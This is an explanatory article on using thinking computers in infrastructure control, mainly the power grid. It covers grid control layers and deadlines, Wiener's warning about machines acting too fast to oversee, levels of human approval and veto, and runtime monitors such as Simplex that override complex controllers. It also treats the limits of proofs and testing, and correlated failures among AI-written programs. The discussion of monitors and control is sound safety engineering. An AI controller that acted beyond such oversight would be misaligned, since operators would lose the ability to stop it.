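# Thinking computers in the real-time control of infrastructure and the coordination of events worldwide

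## The prediction, and how infrastructure is controlled

Power grids, waterworks, pipelines and aircraft depend on automatic control. A controller is a device or program that reads measurements and sets valves, switches, power levels or prices in response. Most are simple, such as a thermostat, a car's cruise control, or a relay that opens a circuit when the current is too high. Since at least 1960, scientists and engineers have predicted software clever enough to share in people's decisions about such equipment, fast enough to keep up with it, and connected widely enough to coordinate events around the world. The electric grid is the main test of that prediction. It already connects generators thousands of kilometres apart, and the loss of one affects all the others within seconds.

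### Six decades of the same forecast

The prediction had no single source, but the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider gave an early and unusually full version in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He wanted computers to help people formulate problems as well as solve them, and to take part in thinking that has to happen in "real time", meaning too fast for the usual way of using a computer. In his example, a commander in a battle formulates a problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate the answer, but by then the battle is long over. Almost none of that delay is computation, so a faster processor alone would not have helped.

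Licklider also divided the work between people and computers. People would set goals, judge results and deal with very improbable situations, whose combined probability he thought "often much too large to neglect". Computers would do the routine work between decisions and make elementary evaluations of proposed actions. He pictured "thinking centers" 10 or 15 years ahead, connected in a network by wide-band lines. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines alone would do little thinking of military significance before 1980. That left about 15 years to use the partnership between people and computers, though Licklider remarked that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

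Sixteen years later Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, applied the idea to ordinary objects. In "Fairy Tales", a September 1976 lecture reprinted in Carnegie Mellon University's *Mind Matters* (1992), he argued that computers apply knowledge to action and were becoming smaller, cheaper, faster and more reliable all at once. Intelligent behaviour could therefore be built into every corner of the world. He imagined brakes that know how to stop on wet pavement, bridges that look out for the people crossing them, and streetlights that know the way.

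The power engineer Ganesh Kumar Venayagamoorthy applied the forecast to the power grid. According to Missouri S&T's *'Thinking machines' will run future power grids* (2011), he held that plans for a "smart" grid could not succeed without machines that make decisions, adapt to unfamiliar situations and learn from changes around them, because traditional technology would fail as wind and solar power grew. He wanted to build these machines partly from "adaptive critic designs", in which one part of a computer network learns from another as a student learns from a teacher. One of their jobs would be to send surplus wind power to storage when demand is low. In another line of research, he used living networks of rat brain cells to control simulated grids.

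In 2015 the online magazine *Edge* asked its contributors about machines that think. In *eGaia*, the Berkeley computer scientist Marti Hearst (2015) expected sensors and automation to spread everywhere long before anyone built a stand-alone artificial mind, if anyone ever did. Her evidence included Copenhagen streetlights designed to turn on only when they sense a cyclist, which is close to what Newell had wished for. In *Distributed Collective Intelligence*, the sociologist Dirk Helbing (2015) expected people to become nodes in a worldwide network of intelligences. In *It's Going To Be A Wild Ride*, the astrophysicist John Mather (2015) thought machines were growing more interesting as they gained "control and sense of physical things", directly or through people. He did not know who would be clever enough to keep them under control, and he worried as much about human mischief as about the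 machines.

These statements bundle three claims together:

- Software shares decisions with people.
- Software acts in real time, so that its answer arrives before a deadline set by the physical process, whether that is milliseconds or minutes away.
- Software coordinates activity in distant places.

Evidence for one part of the prediction is not evidence for the rest. A program that advises a control room about next month's maintenance helps people make a decision, with little time pressure. A relay in a substation reacts in milliseconds without human input. An auction that schedules tomorrow's power stations coordinates a whole region but doesn't have to work in real time. The forecasts also differ in strength. Venayagamoorthy's is a claim of necessity, so a grid that ran well on conventional control with a lot of wind and solar power would refute it. Hearst's requires no breakthrough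 in machine intelligence, and she considered it partly fulfilled when she wrote.

### Wiener's warning

Two months after Licklider's paper appeared, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that the same difference in speed between people and machines could be dangerous. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He argued roughly as follows.

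1. Over a limited range of tasks, machines act far faster than people.
2. Machines that learn can arrive at strategies their designers did not foresee. Wiener's evidence was checkers programs that beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.
3. People may therefore understand what a machine is doing only after it has finished, even if nothing in its behaviour is beyond understanding in principle.
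4. Stopping a machine takes information as well as a switch. Someone who does not know that things are going wrong has no reason to reach for the switch.
5. The purpose that people put into a machine may be an incomplete version of what they want.

Anyone who starts a machine that acts too quickly and irrevocably to be interrupted should first be quite sure that its purpose is the one they really want.

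The warning depends more on the fourth premise than on speed. Wiener compared the uninformed supervisor to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because the body sends back no information about its position. He also imagined a bottle factory with a program that maximises production. The program bankrupts the owner, who learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Everything in the factory happens slowly enough for a person to follow, but the owner lacks the right information. The warning therefore covers slow systems that nobody is watching as well as fast ones.

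The conclusion is weaker where an operator can undo the action. Lowering a power station's output by mistake costs some money, but a second instruction reverses it. No later instruction can undo the damage from cutting off a city or spinning a turbine until it breaks.

Newell answered the worry in his 1976 lecture, though he addressed the folk tale behind it and did not mention Wiener. In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" a boy enchants a broom to carry water and cannot make it stop. Newell saw the broom as a program with a bug, running on a primitive system with no panic button. He argued that early computers were rigid because memory and processing were expensive, and that cheaper ones would let a program take account of circumstances, so the brooms would stop when things went wrong. He called the worry a half-fallacy. His answer deals well with rigidity but less well with Wiener's fifth premise,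 because someone must still correctly specify what counts as "wrong", and Wiener's checkers programs threatened their makers' confidence precisely because they were not rigid.

### Feedback

A thermostat uses the same basic mechanism as nearly all automatic control. It repeatedly measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the chosen temperature, and switches the boiler on or off. Engineers call this a feedback loop because each action affects the next measurement. The thermostat needs no weather forecast or model of the house. If someone opens a window, the room cools and the boiler comes on.

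Delay makes feedback control less accurate and can make it unstable. Suppose a boiler warms a room by 0.1 degrees a minute and the thermostat's reading is ten minutes old. When the reading reaches the target of 20 degrees, the room is already at 21. The boiler switches off and the room cools past the target, but the thermostat detects this ten minutes late as well, so the temperature keeps swinging up and down indefinitely. A boiler three times as powerful would overshoot by three degrees. When information is old, a strong response is worse than a weak one. Engineers can use control theory to calculate how much delay a given loop will tolerate.

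A person can also be part of the control loop. In advisory use, the software makes recommendations to a person who operates the equipment, whereas in closed-loop use its output changes the equipment without a person approving each action.

The most important control loop on a power grid holds the frequency steady. The generators in a connected region turn in step, at a speed that corresponds to 60 hertz (cycles per second) in North America. When customers draw more power than the generators supply, the difference comes out of the energy stored in the spinning machines, which slow down, and the frequency falls. When supply exceeds demand, the frequency rises. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets the continent's grid standards, compares this to a water system in its *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021). The power stations are pumps and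 the frequency is the water level in the tank, which has to stay within very tight limits while customers open and close their taps as they please.

### Four layers and their deadlines

Grid engineers divide grid control into layers by how quickly each must act. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto (2023) describe a hierarchy across both space and time, with a preference for local measurements because they arrive with the least delay.

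**Protection** systems have milliseconds to act. They are simple, separate equipment that disconnects plant when a limit is crossed, regardless of the controller's commands. When lightning or a broken part causes a short circuit, a protective relay detects the abnormal current and voltage and signals a circuit breaker to open. NERC's *Reliability Fundamentals of System Protection* (2010) distinguishes protection from control, which adjusts voltages and power flows to keep them within set limits. According to the trade site Energy Central, relaying and fault detection operate on a timescale of microseconds to milliseconds.

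**Frequency control** has to work within seconds. On a large grid, a generator drops out almost every day, and the frequency starts to fall. The spinning mass of the remaining machines slows the fall, and governors, which work like cruise control, feed those machines more steam or water. Electric motors also slow down and draw less power. In one case NERC describes from the western United States and Canada, the frequency reached its lowest point about 10 seconds after the loss. If the frequency falls too far, relays cut off blocks of customers within fractions of a second to keep the power on for the rest.

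All of this halts the fall but does not bring the frequency back to 60 hertz. That job belongs to automatic generation control, a program in a control centre that collects data every two to six seconds and sends power stations new instructions over the following minutes. Each control area computes a number called its area control error. Leaving out small corrections for meters and clocks, the formula is

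ACE = (actual net export − scheduled net export) − 10*B* × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

where *B*, a negative number in megawatts per tenth of a hertz, expresses how much the area must help when the frequency strays. NERC's worked example has an area with *B* = −50 that has agreed to buy 300 megawatts and is taking in 310, while the frequency stands at 60.01. Its first term is −310 − (−300) = −10. The second works out at −5, and subtracting it gives −10 + 5 = −5 megawatts. The area should generate 5 megawatts *more*, although the frequency is already slightly high, because it is taking 10 megawatts more than it agreed to and the high frequency excuses only half of that.

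This bears on the third claim in the prediction. Each area uses the flows at its borders and the frequency, which is the same everywhere on the grid. If every area corrects its own error, the whole grid stays in balance. Distant machines were coordinating this way, using simple arithmetic, before anyone proposed giving them intelligence. A thinking program therefore counts as evidence for the prediction only if it improves on this arrangement.

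**Dispatch** has minutes. It decides how much each running power station should produce, at the lowest cost that the network can bear. Physics Forums' *What Happens When You Flip the Light Switch* allows 15 to 30 minutes for calculating each new schedule. The Caltech engineer Steven Low (2022) writes the underlying problem, known as optimal power flow, in one line:

minimise *c*(*u*, *x*) subject to *f*(*u*, *x*) = 0 and *g*(*u*, *x*) ≤ 0

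Here *u* stands for the settings the operator can choose, *x* for the resulting state of the network, and *c* for the cost function. In dispatch, *f* expresses the physics, which the answer must obey exactly, and *g* expresses the limits on lines and generators.

**Planning** allows a day or more for decisions. Large power stations take hours to start, so grid operators decide 12 to 36 hours ahead which ones to switch on, according to Low. A training chart from ESMAP, the World Bank's energy programme, extends this timeline to maintenance, scheduled one to three years ahead, and to new power stations and lines, planned 20 years ahead.

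The borders between the layers are not sharp, and different authors draw them in different places. But the layers differ so much in speed that this hardly matters for what follows.

### Where a slow program fits

A program that reasons through intermediate steps before it answers, as a large language model can, might take 20 seconds. In that time, 60-hertz current goes through 1,200 cycles, and a short circuit would do its damage in the first few. If the grid lost a generator, the answer would come about 10 seconds after the frequency had reached its lowest point. Automatic generation control recalculates its error at least every six seconds, so the program would be responding to a figure that had since been replaced at least three times. For dispatch every 15 minutes, however, 20 seconds is about 2 per cent of the time available. Twelve hours before the day being planned, there would be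 time to run the program more than 2,000 times in a row.

| Layer | Deadline | What a 20-second program could do |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Milliseconds | Propose relay settings in advance |
| Frequency control | Seconds, up to a few minutes for full recovery | Tune the fast controllers and study their records |
| Dispatch | Minutes | Calculate or check the schedule itself |
| Planning | A day to decades | Take part in any of the work |

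The slowest response matters more here than the average. A program that usually answers in two seconds but occasionally takes ninety will sometimes miss a one-minute deadline, and the slow answer may well come during an unusual fault that sets off many alarms. Faster processors would reduce some of the delay, but measurements would still take time to reach a distant computer, and commands would take time to return.

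The right-hand column also shows how a slow program can influence a fast layer without working inside it. Newell described programs as "frozen action to be thawed when needed", and a relay setting fits that description. An engineer reasons for days, and the relay applies the result in milliseconds, perhaps years later. A reasoning program could do some of the engineer's work, but its mistakes would then have no effect until a fault occurred, when it would be too late for anyone to step in. Wiener's conclusion applies fully here. However, engineers can test a setting against many simulated faults before they install it, which they cannot do with an answer that a program works out during an emergency.

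### Four ways to share a decision

The claim that software shares decisions is vague unless it specifies who has the final say. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT faced this problem with remotely operated undersea vehicles. Their *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) proposed a scale of ten levels. At the first level, the person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out. At the tenth, the computer decides whether to do the job, does it if so, and decides whether to tell the person. Four groups of these levels are enough for infrastructure.

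- **Advise** (levels 2 to 4). The program lists options or recommends one, and a person chooses and acts.
- **Act on approval** (level 5). The program selects an action and carries it out once a person agrees.
- **Act unless vetoed** (level 6). The program announces an action and goes ahead unless a person objects in time.
- **Act alone** (levels 7 to 10). The program acts. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in how much it reports afterwards, and at level 10 it also decides whether to do the job at all.

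Approval and veto can look the same on a control-room screen. But if the operator is busy with something else, an action that requires approval doesn't happen, while an action subject to veto goes ahead. Neither default is always safer. If the frequency is collapsing and the proposed action is to disconnect some customers, waiting for a reply could black out the whole grid.

The deadlines limit the choice further. If an operator needs a minute to read a proposal, check it and decide, approval works for dispatch and planning. At the speed of frequency control, a five-second veto amounts to letting the computer act alone, because the operator has no time to find out whether to use it. Even with plenty of time, people often supervise automation poorly.

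Licklider's division of labour, which gave the rare cases to people, needs amending on this point. A short circuit on any particular line is rare, but relays deal with it because no person could react in time. People are left with trouble that is both rare and slow, or that nobody foresaw. Licklider had noticed something similar in the large military computer systems of his day, where operators mainly performed the functions that engineers had failed to automate. He called those systems "semi-automatic" and refused to count them as partnerships. By his standard, having a person in the control room does not show that software and people are sharing decisions.

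### When safety and reliability conflict

Reliability means that a system keeps doing its job, and safety means that it does not injure people or wreck equipment. The two usually go together, but a protective relay on a transmission line shows how they can diverge.

On a hot afternoon the line carries an unusually heavy current. The cause might be a distant short circuit or a million air conditioners. If the relay disconnects the line, the line is safe, but customers may lose power, and the current shifts to neighbouring lines that are also heavily loaded. If the relay waits and there is a fault, equipment burns. A more sensitive setting protects the line better but interrupts the supply more often. NERC calls the certainty that a relay will act when it should "dependability", and the certainty that it will not act when it should not "security", which here does not mean cybersecurity. The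 *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025), from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that work with NERC, counts both errors as misoperations, along with acting too late, and notes that misoperations tend to make outages worse.

Adding a second relay does not remove the conflict between missing faults and tripping wrongly. Suppose, with invented figures, that each relay misses 1 fault in 100 and trips wrongly in 1 of every 100 harmless disturbances, and that their errors are independent. If either relay can open the breaker, the pair misses only 1 fault in 10,000, but wrong trips nearly double, to about 2 in 100 disturbances. If both relays must agree, wrong trips fall to 1 in 10,000, but missed faults rise to about 2 in 100. The designer has to decide which error is worse on that line. A flaw in software common to both relays would invalidate these figures in either arrangement,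 because the errors would no longer be independent.

Beyond the line itself, safety depends on reliability. A blackout stops lifts, traffic signals and home medical equipment, so a relay that blacks out a city to protect its own line has not made anyone safer. A single accuracy figure cannot show whether a learned program could do the relay's job, because faults are so rare that a program that never disconnected anything would be right far more than 99 per cent of the time.

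## What mathematics can and cannot guarantee

Unlike a test, which covers only the cases somebody tried, a proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including faults too rare to turn up in testing. Engineers would therefore like to have one before they let a learned program control a relay or a turbine. They can prove a good deal, such as how much delay a control loop tolerates, or that a simple monitor will keep a far more complicated program within limits. The weak point is nearly always the assumptions, because they describe physical equipment such as pumps, sensors and power lines, and engineers cannot prove mathematically that those descriptions are accurate.

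### How much delay a loop tolerates

The thermostat with the old reading overshot its target and kept swinging. A slightly better controller makes large corrections to large errors and small corrections to small ones, and for this kind algebra gives the exact point at which delay makes it unstable. Let *x*(*k*) be the error at step *k*. At every step the controller subtracts a fraction *g*, called the gain, of the error it sees, but its reading is *d* steps old:

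*x*(*k*+1) = *x*(*k*) − *g*·*x*(*k*−*d*)

The loop is stable, meaning that the error dies away from any starting point, if the gain is above zero and below

2·sin(π / (2(2*d*+1)))

with the angle in radians. The limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with one step of delay and 0.618 with two. A gain of 0.8 is therefore safe with a delay of one step and unsafe with two. The table follows an error that jumps from 0 to 10 at step 0.

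| Step | No delay | One step of delay | Two steps of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −6 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.0 | −7.6 | −6 |
| 5 | 0.0 | −2.8 | −14 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 3.3 | −15.6 |
| 7 | 0.0 | 5.5 | −10.8 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 12.9 |
| 10 | 0.0 | −3.8 | 21.5 |

With one step of delay, the controller subtracts 8 from the error twice, because its second reading still shows 10. The error overshoots to −7.6, but the later swings get smaller. With two steps of delay, the controller subtracts 8 three times, and the error swings to −15.6, then to 21.5, and then to −32 five steps after the table ends.

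The formula comes from the borderline case, in which the error swings forever without growing or shrinking. If each step advances the swing by an angle θ, the equation holds only when θ = π/(2*d*+1) and *g* = 2·sin(θ/2).

Automatic generation control, the program that brings a grid's frequency back to normal, might run every four seconds. If a reasoning program took 20 seconds to answer, its corrections would arrive five steps late and the limit would fall to about 0.28, a seventh of the limit without delay. A real grid is more complicated than this equation, so the figure is only illustrative, but the program would have to correct errors slowly however good its reasoning was.

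Prediction can partly compensate for delay. A controller that stores its recent corrections and has an exact model of their effects can calculate the present error from an old reading and use the full gain again. It still cannot account for a disturbance that happened after the reading, and if its model of the equipment is wrong, the instability can return. *On the Reliability of AI Planning Software in Real-Time Applications* (Chen, Bastani and Tsao, 1995) defines reliability as the probability that a system successfully plans and carries out a response before its deadline, so a planning program with no bugs can still fail by responding too late.

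### Overriding a complicated program with a simple one

Runtime assurance lets a simple, verified monitor override a complex controller while it runs. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha summed up as "using simplicity to control complexity". *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have a fast program that they cannot verify and a slow one that they can. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not add, delete or change items, and they check whether the result is in order, which takes little time. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, even if the fast program is broken or a person does its work.

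Nobody can check a command to a turbine in quite this way, because the right command may be unknown. Simplex instead checks whether the command leaves a way out:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor reads the state of the equipment and calculates where the command would take it.
3. If a simple backup controller could still keep the equipment safe from there, the command goes through.
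4. If not, a switch sends the backup controller's command instead.
5. The complex controller gets control back once the danger has passed, or after a person has looked into the problem.

The proof is short. Suppose the equipment starts in a state from which the backup can keep it safe. Every command that goes through leads to another such state, and so does every command from the backup. The equipment therefore never leaves these states, whatever commands the complex controller sends.

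Some states that break no rule are still unsafe, because the system can no longer avoid breaking one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit the wall yet, but it is going to. If the brakes can take 8 metres per second off its speed every second, the fastest safe speed at that distance is about 7 miles per hour, and a car doing 100 has to start braking 125 metres away. A monitor that only checks whether the equipment is within its limits now will often act too late.

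In May 2016 this kind of system, with a person as the unverified complex controller, saved a student pilot over Arizona. He passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

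The designers of that system ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions third. People disable a monitor that intervenes too often, and it then protects nobody. One pilot said during development that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. The designers therefore had test pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. They set the automatic manoeuvre to start later than an alert pilot would act, with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

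### Barrier functions

A switch between two controllers can be rough, like a car whose only safety feature is to slam on the brakes. It can also flip back and forth near the edge of the safe region, which engineers call chattering. A control barrier function allows gentler corrections. The designer chooses a quantity *h* that measures the remaining margin, positive when the equipment is safe and zero at the limit, and the filter enforces

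d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

where d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which the margin changes. In words, the margin may shrink by at most a fraction α of itself per unit of time.

In a water tank with a limit of 10 metres, a present level of 8 metres, and α = 0.1 per minute, the margin is 2 metres, so the level may rise by at most 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 metres per minute. At 9 metres the fastest permitted rise is 0.1 metres per minute, and at 9.9 metres it is 1 centimetre per minute. Even if the tank always fills as fast as the rule permits, the margin after *t* minutes is 2*e*^(−0.1*t*), which never reaches zero. The level is 9.26 metres after 10 minutes and 9.8 metres after 23.

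The filter changes each command as little as possible. If a program's command would raise the level by 0.1 metres per minute, the filter passes it unaltered. If the command would raise the level by 0.5 metres per minute, the filter reduces the inflow so that the level rises by only 0.2. With several valves and several limits, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step to find the permitted command closest to the original.

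Engineers disagree about how well barrier filters work in practice. Hobbs and colleagues say the filters remove the chatter of simple switching but require more computing. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chattering among the filters' problems, along with the computation needed to solve an optimisation problem while the equipment runs, and favours Simplex where computing power and time are short.

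### What both methods assume

Simplex and barrier functions both depend on a correct model, accurate measurements and an available fallback. The tank example shows what happens when each of these fails.

- **The model is wrong.** A leaking valve lets in enough water to raise the level by an extra 0.02 metres per minute, and the filter's model leaves it out. The level can pass the limit and settle at 10.2 metres.
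- **The measurement is wrong.** The sensor reads half a metre low. The filter keeps the reading below 10 metres, as promised, while the water rises towards 10.5. If the first reading was 8 metres and the tank fills as fast as the rule permits, the water passes the real limit after about 14 minutes.
- **The fallback is missing.** In a storm the level rises by 0.05 metres per minute even with every valve shut and the pumps at full power. Above 9.5 metres no command satisfies the rule. If storms last at most 20 minutes, the operator can keep the level below 9 metres beforehand, but if they can last indefinitely, no level is safe.

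Designers can allow for errors whose size they can bound. If the hidden inflow is never more than 0.02 metres per minute, the filter can subtract that amount from the rise it permits, which leaves 0.18 metres per minute at a level of 8 metres. This restricts the program more, but it restores the guarantee for errors within the bound, though not for larger ones.

The last assumption is the hardest to meet on a power grid. A car can stop and an aircraft can circle, but a grid has to keep running, because switching it off causes the blackout that everyone wants to avoid. The natural fallback is the conventional control that ran the grid before. According to Sha, the Boeing 777 uses a similar arrangement. Its sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a secondary controller can handle, and the secondary controller uses control laws from the 747, which had been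 in service for more than 25 years.

This creates a difficulty for Venayagamoorthy's claim that grids with a lot of wind and solar power cannot do without thinking machines. If he is right, conventional control cannot serve as the fallback on those grids, and Simplex has nothing to switch to. Thinking machines are useful but not necessary on any grid where conventional control can serve as the fallback. Engineers could still build a new fallback simple enough to verify, or keep the grid within a smaller operating range that conventional control can handle, but some of the savings that justified the thinking machine may disappear.

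### Proofs about neural networks

Runtime assurance treats the complex controller as a closed box, whereas formal verification tries to prove something about the controller itself. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple arithmetic, and training sets its numerical parameters. A verifier takes a range of inputs and a property of the outputs, and either proves that every input in the range produces an output with that property or finds an input that does not.

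Most verifiers calculate the range of values each layer can output from the range of its inputs. Suppose one unit computes 2*x* − 1 and replaces negative results with zero. If *x* lies between 0.4 and 0.6, then 2*x* − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and the output lies between 0 and 0.2. This one calculation proves that the output is below 0.3 for infinitely many values of *x*. The ranges become too wide when units depend on each other. If two units both output *x*, and *x* lies between 0 and 1, their difference is always zero, but simple range arithmetic gives anything from −1 to 1. The verifier can then analyze each half of the input range separately, which narrows the answer to between −0.5 and 0.5, and split again if necessary. The number of pieces can double with each round of splitting, which makes large networks hard to verify.

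An annual competition shows what researchers attempt. In 2025 it had 8 teams and 25 sets of problems, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 competition listed 13 tools and 30 sets, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe. Four of them show the range:

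| Task of the network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a small drone | 275 | The drone's motion is stable within a given region |
| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | The output stays close to that of a simple linear model |
| Predicting power-station schedules | 4,000 to 680,000 | No limit is broken by more than a set tolerance |
| Recognising images | 138 million | Small changes to pixels do not change the answer |

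These are the sizes of the problems the tools were given, and a tool can run out of time on any of them. The proof of stability is closest to what a grid operator would want from a controller, but it covers by far the smallest network. It also uses a second neural network to approximate how the drone flies, so it still assumes that the model is correct.

The scheduling problem concerns optimal power flow, the calculation at the centre of dispatch. A neural network predicts a solution from the demand at each point on the grid. Near a known workable case, the verifier checks that power balances at every junction and that lines, generators and voltages stay within their limits. The designers allow small violations because a prediction seldom satisfies the equations exactly. They also acknowledge that their variations in demand do not exactly match physical laws. With such a proof, an operator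 would still know that no demand pattern in the whole range leads to a large violation, which no sample of test days could establish. The time limit averages 10 minutes per proof, so the work belongs in the weeks before installation.

Verifiers are programs too, and they have bugs. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. A subtler problem is that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic while computers round, so a result very close to a limit can depend on the machine that computes it. The organisers tightened their rules in 2026 because two contradictory answers could in principle both have counted as correct under the old ones. Vibecheck, the tool in second place, was built in two months, largely by Anthropic's Claude Code under the direction of researchers at Stony Brook University.

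Mathematical proofs about language models are out of reach, partly because the models have billions of parameters and partly because researchers would have to write down the property they want to prove. "Line 4 carries less than 300 megawatts" is already a statement about numbers, but somebody would have to turn "The advice to the operator is sound" into one before anyone could prove it.

### The statistics of rare failure

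Where people cannot prove that a program is safe, they rely on experience, such as years of operation without an accident. If a program fails at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of no failures in *T* hours is *e*^(−λ*T*). That chance drops to 5 per cent when λ*T* is about 3, so *T* hours without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 3/*T*.

| Failure rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours needed | One copy running continuously |
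|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

The last row matters because commercial aviation requires that catastrophic failures be "extremely improbable", which means about one in a billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined the ways around this arithmetic and found none practical. In their example, a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

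They also looked at whether engineers could extrapolate from the bugs already fixed. In one program, fixing bugs had lowered the chance of failure per input from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. If that trend continued, engineers would have to fix 23 bugs before the program was good enough, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Slow decisions are an exception, because a program that makes one decision a day has far fewer chances to go wrong than a flight controller that makes ten or more a second. If each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that 1.32 years of testing would be enough for a daily decision. A reasoning program that needs 20 seconds per test would take 200 times as long, about 264 years, but a thousand copies running in parallel could finish in about three months. Testing is therefore much more practical for software that schedules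 power stations for the next day than for software that keeps the grid's frequency steady. However, something has to judge every answer, and the tests have to resemble the days the program will face. If the simulator cannot produce a certain kind of storm, even hundreds of millions of simulated days reveal little about how the program would handle one.

A fleet also helps with the more modest targets. A hundred devices in separate places could demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour in about four months, but a national control room has no such fleet. Strictly, the count of operating hours also starts again whenever the software changes, which is awkward for models that their makers replace every few months.

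A Bayesian calculation is just as discouraging. If all failure rates seemed equally plausible at the start, the chance of surviving another *t* hours after *T* hours without failure is *T*/(*T*+*t*). After one year without failure, the chance of a second is 1 in 2, and the chance of ten more years is 1 in 11. People with other good reasons to trust a program can claim more, but then the claim rests mainly on those reasons and the testing adds little. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, called the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites his 1993 work with Lorenzo Strigini on the same limits, and notes that IEC 61508, the international standard that defines safety integrity levels, recognises them. The standard recommends statistical testing but accepts that such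 testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

### Programs that fail together

As with the paired relays, the calculated benefit of redundancy depends on errors being independent. If three separately written programs vote, each fails once in a million runs, and their errors are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. For a program that runs once a second, as in Butler and Finelli's example, that is a chance of about 1 in 100 million per hour. Without independence, the chance per hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

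Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities work separately from the same specification for a simple anti-missile program, which had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more, alongside a trusted reference version.

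Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and six of those never failed. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, about 127 such inputs would be expected, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed.

The shared mistakes came from the difficulty of the problem. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically valid but gives wrong results when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. Using programmers from two universities did not prevent shared mistakes, since all the common faults in the first analysis appeared at both. The most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as the others.

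The experiment used one problem, short programs and mostly inexperienced programmers, and Knight and Leveson said the result might not extend to other software. Supporters of voting attacked the work so strongly that the two published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had claimed only that voting could be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

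Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of these failed together on 429 inputs, against 115 expected. Even among pairs of failing programs from different tools, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs used the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle around them.

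Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and 68 per cent of the groups never failed, compared with 56 per cent of the single programs. However, one program with 10,469 failures accounted for more than half of the single programs' total. Without it, their average falls to about 173, so voting helped mainly by outvoting one program that was clearly worse than the rest. The groups that did fail failed on an average of about 416 inputs, because two members shared a mistake and outvoted the third.

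This is common-cause failure, in which several supposedly separate parts fail for one shared reason. It applies to any plan to have several language models check each other's commands. Their agreement is some evidence, but it does not justify multiplying their error rates together. Trials also cannot show whether failures are independent at the level of reliability that critical equipment needs. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail together only around once in 10 billion hours. Joint failures are therefore roughly a thousand times more frequent than independence would predict, yet a hundred years of testing would probably not reveal one.

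### Giving the guarantee to an optimiser

One response is to stop relying on AI for guarantees. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Assured Autonomy*, argue that a language model produces plausible continuations, while operations require actions that satisfy hard constraints. Prompting the model to respect a limit makes violations less likely but does not rule them out. They would let generative AI propose actions and produce scenarios, and leave control to optimisation with explicit constraints, backed by monitoring and a fallback. The more freedom the AI has, the more of these safeguards it needs. The article is conceptual and reports no trial, but a small example can test the argument.

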